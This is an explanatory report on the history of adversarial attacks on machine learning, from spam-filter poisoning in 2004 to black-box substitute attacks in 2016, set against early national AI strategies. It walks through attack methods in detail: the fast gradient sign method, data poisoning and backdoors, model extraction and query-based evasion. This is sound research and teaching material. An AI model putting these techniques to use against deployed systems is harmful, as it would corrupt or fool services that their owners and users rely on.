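# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in the national AI strategies of the mid-2010s

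## What an adversarial attack is, and what a national AI strategy does

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system make mistakes, leak information or fail by exploiting how it learns or decides. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such programs and defences against them. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out aims for AI research, use and oversight. In this report, the term also covers national plans for AI research.

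By 2014 researchers had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture. In October 2016 the United States government included a paragraph on the problem in its National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, and by the end of 2018 Canada, Finland, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom had AI strategies of their own. This report focuses on the years from 2014 to 2018 and follows the aftermath to December 2026.

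### How a classifier learns, and where it goes wrong

Most of the early research concerned classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described the usual way of building one in a review for the journal *Nature*. Engineers collect a large set of images and label each with its category. Given an image, the model produces a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. Before training, the right category seldom has the highest score. A formula measures how far the scores are from the desired ones, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. It repeats this over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. A typical large network of 2015 could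 have hundreds of millions of weights. The engineers then measure the model's performance on a test set, images that were not used in training. In the review's illustration, a network given a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog, produced scores of 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "Papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Training divides this space into regions, one per category, and the surface between two regions is called the decision boundary. The training examples constrain the boundary only where they lie, so elsewhere its position depends on whatever weights the training produced.

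Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explained the security implications in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper). According to the theory behind this kind of learning, a classifier trained on enough examples will probably have an average error close to the best achievable. This result applies only to the average error on data from the same source as the training data. A classifier could even reach 100% accuracy on ordinary inputs while being wrong throughout regions where ordinary inputs almost never fall, and an attacker can choose an input from those regions.

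That explains why there is room for error. It doesn't explain why such tiny changes are enough, and on this point the best-known answer came later. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. To a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a clue than a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. Their definitions are short. Take two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and call any function f that assigns a number to an image a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

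E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker may make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the model on normal pictures, but an attacker can flip it.

To support this argument, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary labelled photographs very slightly, so that an existing classifier put each one in a wrong category, and then relabelled each photograph with that category. To a person, the resulting collection looked like a pile of mislabelled photographs. A new classifier trained only on this collection still achieved good accuracy on the original, unaltered test images, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the categories. Ilyas and colleagues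 acknowledge in footnotes that adversarial examples may have other causes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) introduces their account as one among many. Officials writing about the problem in 2016, before this work, had no agreed explanation of it. Researchers at the time tended to treat such errors as aberrations caused by the large number of dimensions or by statistical flukes in the training data.

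### Where an attacker can strike

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of an antivirus program that keeps learning from the software it meets. An attacker first distributes a harmless program that resembles the planned malware. The antivirus program learns that such code is safe, and the attacker then releases the malware. Even a small share of malicious data can have a large effect. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites a test on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

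A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A road-sign classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those with a particular sticker, which it reads as speed limits. Attackers can plant a backdoor through the training data, or by training the model for a customer who has outsourced the work. The customer's tests are unlikely to expose the backdoor, because the model performs well on signs without the sticker.

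An attacker can tamper with a model or its code before others download it. Training is expensive, so developers often download a finished model and adapt it, and the tampering reaches everyone who uses that download. Kumar and colleagues describe a check of one public collection that found one model whose digital fingerprint did not match the one its authors had published, and 22 others with no fingerprint to check.

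An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered stone building at Georgetown. A common image-recognition model classified the original photograph as a castle with 85.8% confidence. After a series of small changes, invisible to the eye, the same model classified it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Each version Lohn tried took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. The changes don't always need to be subtle, since someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold any squiggle up to its camera.

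**The outputs.** The remaining attacks extract secrets by asking questions and studying the answers.

- Model extraction means copying a model by querying it and learning from its answers. A rival could send a lender's credit-scoring service one invented applicant after another until its own copy gives the same verdicts. Researchers did this to a credit model on a commercial platform with 1,150 queries in ten minutes, according to Kumar and colleagues.
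- Model inversion recovers facts about the training data. With a face-recognition system, the attacker starts from a name and a random image, then keeps whatever small changes make the system more confident that the image shows that person. Lohn compares the process to a police artist's sketch. The technique also works on humbler material: from a model built on a survey about steak and risk-taking, researchers inferred which respondents had admitted to cheating on a partner.
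- Membership inference establishes whether a given record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they have already seen, so unusual confidence about John Doe's symptoms suggests that John Doe was among the patients, even if the company has since deleted the files.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model is a statement of those three things. Papernot and colleagues classified the attacker's aims using the traditional categories of computer security. Attacks on confidentiality expose the model or its data, attacks on integrity produce outputs of the attacker's choosing, and attacks on availability stop the system from giving useful answers. The attacker's capabilities depend on the system. In their example of a program that monitors a computer network for intruders, an insider, who may have the detection model itself, is a much stronger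 opponent than an eavesdropper, who has only recordings of the traffic.

Attackers are also classified by what they know. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, but usage of these terms varies. Papernot and colleagues counted an attacker with even partial information about the model or its training data as white-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, reserves the term for full knowledge and calls everything between white-box and black-box "gray-box". A "white-box" result from 2016 may therefore assume an attacker who knows less than the term now implies.

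Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. Communications of the ACM explained that an attacker who can only send queries to a model can use the answers to train a substitute, build adversarial examples against the substitute and try them on the original. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that transferability arises because two models trained for the same task probably learn the same invisible patterns. Lohn expected the doctored photograph of Healy Hall to confuse other classifiers, but thought it would be harder to make them all label it a triceratops.

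Without a threat model, a claim that a system is robust (that it keeps working when inputs are unusual or hostile) means little. A defence that works against attackers who limit the average change per pixel may fail against attackers who limit the largest change to any one pixel.

### Break-ins, accidents and weapons

In an ordinary software break-in, the attacker finds a mistake in the code, such as a failure to check the length of an input, and uses it to do something the owner never allowed. The programmer then fixes the mistake with a patch. An adversarial attack may involve no such mistake. The attacker submits a picture through the same channel as every other customer, the software runs as written, and the model applies what it learned. Seven of the eleven kinds of attack that Kumar and colleagues listed break no access rule in the traditional technical sense, including poisoning, evasion,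 extraction, inversion and membership inference. Laws that define hacking as unauthorised access presumably fit these cases badly.

These weaknesses are hard to repair. Lohn likens them to flaws in hardware and notes that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. According to the primer, the surrounding system is a more promising safeguard. For example, a car that misreads a stop sign may still brake if its laser detects crossing traffic. Adversarial attacks are not entirely separate from conventional hacking, however. A conventional hacker can break into a database to poison the data, and machine-learning systems run on ordinary software with ordinary bugs, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to conventional cybersecurity.

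A model can fail by accident, without an attacker, when it meets fog, a tilted camera or other conditions absent from its training. Lohn mentions a Twitter system for flagging misinformation about COVID-19 that flagged a remark about "strong AI" that happened to contain the words "oxygen" and "frequency". Lohn presents this as evidence that text systems are open to manipulation, though nobody in the story was manipulating anything, which shows how easily even a careful primer can mix accidents with attacks. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Kumar and colleagues, and later *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), list "natural adversarial examples", inputs that fool a model although no one altered them, among the unintentional failures.

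The same weakness can lead to both accidents and attacks. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, points out that a model which memorises credit-card numbers may reveal them inadvertently, and that an adversary can also look for them. The practical difference is in testing, because engineers can estimate how often fog will occur, whereas an attacker watches the defence and changes tactics in response.

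The third thing is the use of AI as a weapon, for instance to forge a video of a politician. The AI system works as its user intends, and the victim is whoever believes the video. Making the forger's model more robust would help only the forger. But policy documents often put attacks on AI, accidents and attacks using AI under a single heading such as "safety" or "security", so readers have to check which one a sentence is about. Attacks on AI and attacks using AI have also partly merged with the chatbots of the 2020s. Vassilev and colleagues include attacks that defeat a developer's restrictions in order to use the model for harm.

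### What a national AI strategy is

Global Partners Digital's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020) defines a national AI strategy as a document, usually from a government, that sets out a broad approach to AI, areas of focus and planned activities. It is meant to coordinate policies across government so that the country gains as much as possible from the technology with the fewest drawbacks. More than 25 states and regional organisations had published one since 2017. The World Economic Forum also starts its list in 2017, with Canada. The American plan of October 2016 came before both starting points and was a research plan, narrower than most later strategies.

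*An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that ministries of technology, of economics or finance, and of education and science most often take the lead on these strategies. In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has oversight, while France coordinates its policy from the prime minister's office. Work on a strategy often begins with a report or white paper that frames the goals. Officials then consult experts through working groups and workshops, which is one way researchers' technical concerns can enter a government strategy.

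A national AI strategy states the government's own position, even where officials have copied the wording from their advisers, whereas an advisory report makes recommendations that the government is free to decline. A strategy is not a law, so companies cannot be fined for ignoring it. It is not a budget either. Governments usually attach investments to their strategies, sometimes of more than a billion dollars, but the money must still go through the normal process for public spending, and Galindo and colleagues note that governments do not always state annual sums for AI research.

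A national AI strategy can name a problem, which gives research agencies a reason to fund work on it and officials a sentence to cite when they ask for money or rules. It cannot make any system harder to fool. A passage on adversarial attacks shows that someone involved in the drafting thought the subject worth including, but little about what happened next. The absence of such a passage shows even less, because a government may address the subject in a defence or cybersecurity document. A reference to cybersecurity may not concern attacks on AI at all. In a table of the sectors that 21 countries had singled out for AI, Galindo and colleagues marked health care for all of them and cybersecurity for four, but those four entries record an interest in applying AI to cybersecurity rather than in protecting AI.

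## Attacks on learning systems from spam filters to image recognition, 2004 to 2014

By 2013, researchers had been publishing attacks on learning systems for almost a decade, mostly against spam filters, which had real opponents with money at stake. The theory is older. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1993 paper in which Michael Kearns and Ming Li put bounds on the error an adversary can cause by controlling a given fraction of the training examples. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) also dates the field to before 2013, with the subtitle "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning". Communications of the ACM starts its account of attacks on deep learning in 2013, when a team from Google, New York University and elsewhere altered photographs too slightly for anyone to notice and an image-recognition network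 misclassified a school bus as an ostrich.

### Words that carry spam past a filter

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. It gives every word a weight, which depends on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights of the words in a message:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

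A spam filter can work by adding up a score for each word in a message and treating the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Words like "Viagra" raise the total, while words common in office email lower it. A spammer can therefore keep the suspicious words and offset them by adding ordinary ones. Spammers had discovered this for themselves by 2004, and they also broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation.

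*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest between spammer and filter as a game. Standard learning methods assume that the source of the data does not react to the classifier, but spammers change their messages to evade it. In the game, a spammer gains something for each spam message that gets through and loses something for each change made to it. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that bring the message's score below the filter's threshold with the smallest loss, and to leave the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain from delivery. The filter's best response is to estimate how likely each innocent-looking message is to be spam disguised in this way.

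Dalvi and colleagues tested their approach on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, allowing the spammer to add up to 20 words to each spam message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter designed to counter the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. The test favoured the new filter, since each side knew the other's costs and the attack was exactly the one the filter was built for. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, it never settled. The filter stopped treating the spammer's favourite words as signs of legitimate mail, the spammer dropped them, the filter began to treat them as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to them.

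A real spammer cannot look up the filter's weights. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tried two ways around this, described in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The other method put a hidden image in each message that reported back when the message had arrived. A second learning program used these reports to learn which added words had been in the successful messages. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that worked. Graham-Cumming considered this method impractical, and it fails if the email program refuses to load remote images.

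Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a filter, and gave efficient procedures for learning enough about one to attack it. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. Using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, they trained a naive Bayes filter and a "maximum entropy" filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently.

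Adding random dictionary words to spam made it more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Adding common English words worked, but generally took around a thousand or more. The best guess was words that are frequent in ordinary writing and rare in spam. With a suitable collection of texts to count from, fewer than 150 such words would get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

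If the spammer could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it towards a spam message one word at a time, until the filter only just classifies it as spam. The spammer then tests dictionary words by adding each one separately to this message. The good words are those that change the verdict back to legitimate. This type of attack was later called a black-box evasion attack. Lowd and Meek had set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes, so the exact word counts would differ for a working filter. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made the attacks less effective.

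### Ruining the filter

Companies that sold spam filters disagreed about whether spammers could "poison" the filters, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their positions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that poisoning worked against Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little effect. People in this dispute used "poisoning" for adding any words to a message, including words that only helped that message get through. The term now means corrupting the training data, which some of the attacks did. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The share of messages labeled spam that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

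Graham-Cumming tried his own poisoning attack, using thousands of spam messages that each contained a single made-up word such as "HLAHEJGE". The messages diluted the filter's statistics about real spam words. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Marco Barreno and colleagues, provided a clearer vocabulary for attacks by sorting them along three axes. Nelson and colleagues, an overlapping group at the University of California, Berkeley, later explained the axes using spam as the example.

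| Axis | Options | For a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative or exploratory | The attacker gets messages into the training data, or only sends messages to the finished filter and observes its decisions |
| Security violation | Integrity or availability | Spam gets through, or legitimate mail gets blocked |
| Specificity | Targeted or indiscriminate | The attack concerns one particular type of email, or a broad class of it |

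Poisoning attacks are causative and evasion attacks are exploratory. The good-word attacks are exploratory attacks on integrity. The three axes are independent, so they give eight combinations, and the scheme drew attention to some that few people had tried. At least in this form, it has no obvious place for attacks on confidentiality, unlike the later scheme of Papernot and colleagues.

Nelson and colleagues chose one of the neglected combinations, a causative attack on availability. They targeted SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in an organisation that regularly retrains it on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The attack works without anyone making a mistake, because recipients correctly label the messages as spam and retraining then makes the filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

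The arithmetic is simple. SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word,

score(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose that a filter has learned from 5,000 messages of each kind, and that "contract" occurs in 100 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. Then h is 0.02, s is 0.001 and the score is about 0.05, which makes the word a strong sign of legitimate mail. Now the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain "contract". The word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, s rises to about 0.021, and the score climbs to 0.51. The word has become useless as evidence, and the same 101 messages can do this to tens of thousands of words at once.

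In the experiment, the attack messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages (101 added to 10,000) caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would do better without the filter at that error rate. The 1% figure makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was, because the attack messages were enormous. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

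A less noticeable version of the attack targeted a single message. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing the names of a competitor and its products and staff, so that the customer's filter would hide the competing bid. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets, in a test of only 20. One defence tested each new message before the filter learned from it, by training small filters with and without the message, and discarded any message that did too much harm. This caught every dictionary message and flagged no ordinary spam, but it could not catch the targeted attack, because the damage appears only when the target message arrives.

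### Following the slope

The attacks on spam filters exploited a simple structure, a sum of word weights. Two papers by Battista Biggio, of the University of Cagliari, and his co-authors extended poisoning and evasion to classifiers whose boundaries can curve. Both papers use the gradient, which lists how fast some quantity changes as each number the attacker controls increases slightly. The attacker computes the gradient, changes those numbers slightly in the direction that helps most, and repeats.

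Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a popular kind of classifier that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between two categories. The attacker adds one training example x_c with a false label, and chooses x_c to maximise the error that the retrained classifier f makes on a separate set of examples:

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k · f(x_k))

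Here y_k is the correct label, +1 or −1, of example x_k. A term is zero when the classifier gets that example right by a sufficient margin, and grows as the example moves to the wrong side. Moving x_c also changes f, which makes the slope of L hard to calculate. Biggio and colleagues showed that the best boundary shifts smoothly as the added example moves, so they could calculate the slope without retraining from scratch for every position.

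Biggio and colleagues tested their poisoning attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 images to learn from. The attack starts with an ordinary 7 labeled "1" and gradually changes its pixels. In the runs they show, adding one such image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Changing only the label had far less effect. The training sets were small, and results varied considerably from run to run. They also let the attacker know the training data, which they conceded is usually unrealistic, though an attacker could collect similar data instead. Poisoning is a practical worry mainly where a classifier keeps learning from data that outsiders supply, a point that *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) makes about systems retrained on data gathered during use.

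The evasion paper followed in 2013, although the copy now online dates from 2017. In it Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, took a classifier that computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for harmless ones. Starting from a malicious file x₀, the attacker looks for the file x that has

the lowest g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

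where d measures how much the file has changed. Just crossing the boundary would be enough to get through, but the defender could undo that by moving the threshold slightly, so the attacker tries for the most confident mistake possible.

"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" mainly tested its attack on detectors of malicious PDF documents, which counted keywords in the file's internal structure. Removing content from a PDF can break it, but adding content is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. A linear detector, which adds up weighted counts, almost always passed a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of such a detector is the same everywhere, so the attack adds the most useful keyword until it reaches its limit, then moves on to the next. Detectors with curved boundaries took more additions to fool.

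The first version of the attack worked much less well on neural networks because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, which left no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked on these networks too. Testing with only the first version would therefore have made the networks seem safe.

In a second scenario, an attacker without a copy of the detector collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the defender had trained on, and recorded how the detector classified each one. The attacker used the results to train a substitute, then attacked the substitute. The success rate against the detector was only slightly lower than in the first scenario. This method already relied on transferability, although between two classifiers of the same type, and the term was not yet used here.

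### Changes that nobody can see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the problem from a different direction. They wanted to know what large neural networks had learned, and one thing they expected was that a tiny change to a picture would leave the network's answer alone. To test this they looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l to the image x:

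minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and all pixels of x + r between 0 and 1.

Finding the smallest r that produces the label l is hard to do exactly, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. Here |r| is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and c sets how heavily that length is weighted. The loss is large when the network does not give the label l. They searched for a value of c at which the network only just gave the label l.

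"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that, for every image and network tested, a small change to the image could make the network misclassify it. Changes to randomly chosen images made AlexNet, which became famous in 2012 for recognising photographs, label them "ostrich". On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical change per pixel was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The paper called the altered images "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

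Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

They then tested whether an image altered to fool one network would fool another. They split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had different numbers of internal units. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the second half, so it shared no training images with A. The table gives the error rates of all three on test images altered to fool A, with random noise for comparison.

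| Change to the images | Size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, the change had only a modest effect on network C, which misread about 2% of unaltered digits anyway. The enlarged change fooled C 43% of the time, about sixteen times as often as noise of the same size. This was the first systematic measurement of transferability between networks. Other researchers soon used transferability to attack commercial services.

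"Intriguing properties of neural networks" cites none of the earlier work on spam or malware, and neither does its best-known successor, which helps explain why so many readers thought the research began in 2013. Its attacks were still new in some ways. They changed images invisibly, and they fooled the networks that had just transformed image recognition. The spam and PDF attacks had altered material that no human reader was expected to compare with the original, and had targeted systems whose designers knew they had adversaries.

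### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow search to create each adversarial image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single step derived from a linear classifier.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Let the attacker change every input by at most ε. If η is the list of changes, the new score is

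w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Only the last term matters to the attacker. To make it as large as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w), where sign gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ| to the shift, and all the contributions point the same way. If the average absolute weight is m, the total is

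w·η = ε·m·n.

To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign.

Suppose a classifier has 3,000 inputs, about as many as the colour values in a 32 by 32 pixel image, and an average absolute weight of 0.1. It answers "yes" when the score is positive, and it gives one image a score of +2. If an attacker changes each input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 3, to −1, and the answer becomes "no".

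Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.1 and a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.1 × √3,000, or about 0.05, which is too small to matter. The attacker's advantage comes from choosing the directions so that the shifts add up, and it grows with the number of inputs. With 12,000 inputs and the same weights, the coordinated shift would be 12.

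A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance it may be close to linear. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost, the quantity that training tries to reduce, for a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. For a small change η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ,

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels. This has the same form as the linear case, with ∇ₓJ in the place of w, so the same choice of signs gives the largest increase:

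x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Training computes gradients of the loss and uses them to adjust the model's weights so that the loss falls. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker extends this calculation to the image's pixels and changes them to increase the loss. This is a white-box attack because the calculation requires the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on several models. With ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A more elaborate neural network, called a maxout network, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On small colour photographs of objects, with ε = 0.1, another network misclassified 87.15%. The change to the digits was visible, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily. On a large photograph,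 they needed an ε of only 0.007 against GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

The method was fast enough to make adversarial training practical as a defence. In this training, the network learns from both ordinary and altered images, with new alterations generated against it as it changes. This cut the maxout network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and a larger network trained this way also did slightly better on ordinary digits. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise hardly helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%. Combining the votes of twelve networks also hardly helped, as an attack on the whole group succeeded 91.1% of the time.

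### Confidence about nothing

Adversarial examples usually start from a real picture, but in December 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published images that depicted nothing, which they had produced by a process modelled on evolution. Some were regular patterns and others looked like television static. According to Communications of the ACM, networks trained on ordinary photographs identified these images as cheetahs, armadillos and motorcycles.

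Goodfellow and colleagues thought the tens of thousands of generations of evolution were unnecessary. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits. It assigned a probability above one half to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. To get a particular answer, they took random noise and made one small step along the gradient for the desired category. On a network trained on ten kinds of object, this worked on about three in four attempts on average. Aeroplanes were the hardest category, with a success rate of roughly one in four.

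Part of the trouble is that the last stage of most classifiers turns scores into probabilities that must add up to one, so the model labels even a photograph with nothing recognizable in it. Nicolas Papernot, a researcher at Google, told Communications of the ACM that this stage does not let a model refuse to answer.

### Why it happens

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, each so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet so densely scattered that almost every image has one nearby, much as there is a fraction next to every point on a ruler. They said they did not understand the matter deeply. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which might make the score change sharply between neighbouring images.

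Their own measurements fit the pocket explanation badly. One of the models they fooled was a plain linear classifier, whose decision boundary cannot twist. Fooling it took an average change of 0.062, about the same as the 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. Pockets also make transfer hard to understand, because two networks whose boundaries twist at random should not twist in the same places.

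Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, but this lets many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and the direction of the change matters most. When they moved an image steadily in the gradient sign direction, the wrong answers did come in long unbroken stretches. Adversarial examples would also transfer between networks if different networks learned roughly the same weights from the same task. They compared the maxout network with a linear classifier on altered images that both got wrong, and the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network's agreement with an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model, was 54.3%. The RBF network still misread 55.4% of the altered digits,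 but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, it generalises poorly, and their attempts to train deeper versions failed.

This is good evidence that near-linearity accounts for a large part of the effect, and against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that near-linearity explained every error or every case of transfer. It also doesn't explain why the weights line up with patterns that mean nothing to people. The 2019 account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks rely on clues that are real but fragile, partly explains this. The two ideas are compatible, since near-linearity concerns how small changes add up and the 2019 account concerns what the network has learned from its data. There was still no consensus. Oscar Deniz, of the University of Castilla-La Mancha, told Communications of the ACM that the problem lay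 "not in the data, but in the current forms of machine learning".

The later account also changed the outlook for adversarial training. The method had slightly improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits, but subsequent experiments showed that it could just as easily reduce accuracy, which Ilyas attributed to the loss of the fragile clues. A team led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, also found that networks trained this way seemed more prone to the opposite error, giving the same answer for completely different images.

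## Attacks on physical objects, speech and commercial services, 2015 to 2016

The attacks on image recognition in 2013 and 2014 depended on two conditions that a real attacker might not meet. The researchers usually had the network's weights, which a customer of an online service does not have, and they controlled every pixel of the altered image files they gave it, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do. In 2016 researchers showed that attacks could work without one of these conditions, and in a few tests without either. Others found that a commercial service's answers were enough to copy the model behind it, or to work out whose records it was trained on.

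### Fooling a classifier through its answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used only the label that a service returns for each input, discarding the confidence scores that Amazon's service supplied. Like Biggio and colleagues in 2013, they trained a substitute model and relied on transferability, but their target was harder to imitate. Training a neural network normally takes tens of thousands of labelled examples, and an attacker must pay for that many queries and may attract attention by sending them.

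Papernot and colleagues needed fewer queries because they used the partly trained substitute to choose them. The attack on a classifier of handwritten digits works as follows.

1. Collect a few examples. In one test they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send them to the service and record the labels.
3. Train the substitute F on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, make a new one by moving every pixel a small step λ in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the label the service gave: x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_label(x)).
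5. Go back to step 2 with the enlarged collection, which is now twice the size.

Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The new images are poor pictures of digits, but they lie in directions where the answer is changing, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues tried images made with random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful.

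They tested the attack on MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers online. They uploaded 50,000 digits, and after 36 hours the service gave them access to a network with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. The substitute that started from the trackpad digits was only 67% accurate on ordinary test images, yet the MetaMind network misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built against it. When the substitute started from 150 digits in a standard collection instead, the figure rose to 84.24%. After only 800 queries each, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits, respectively.

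The attack first appeared online in February 2016, and these figures are from the version presented at a conference in April 2017. In May 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the method to other kinds of classifier in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, which also included attacks on commercial platforms. They found that a neural network or a simple linear model could stand in for every type of target they tried except decision trees.

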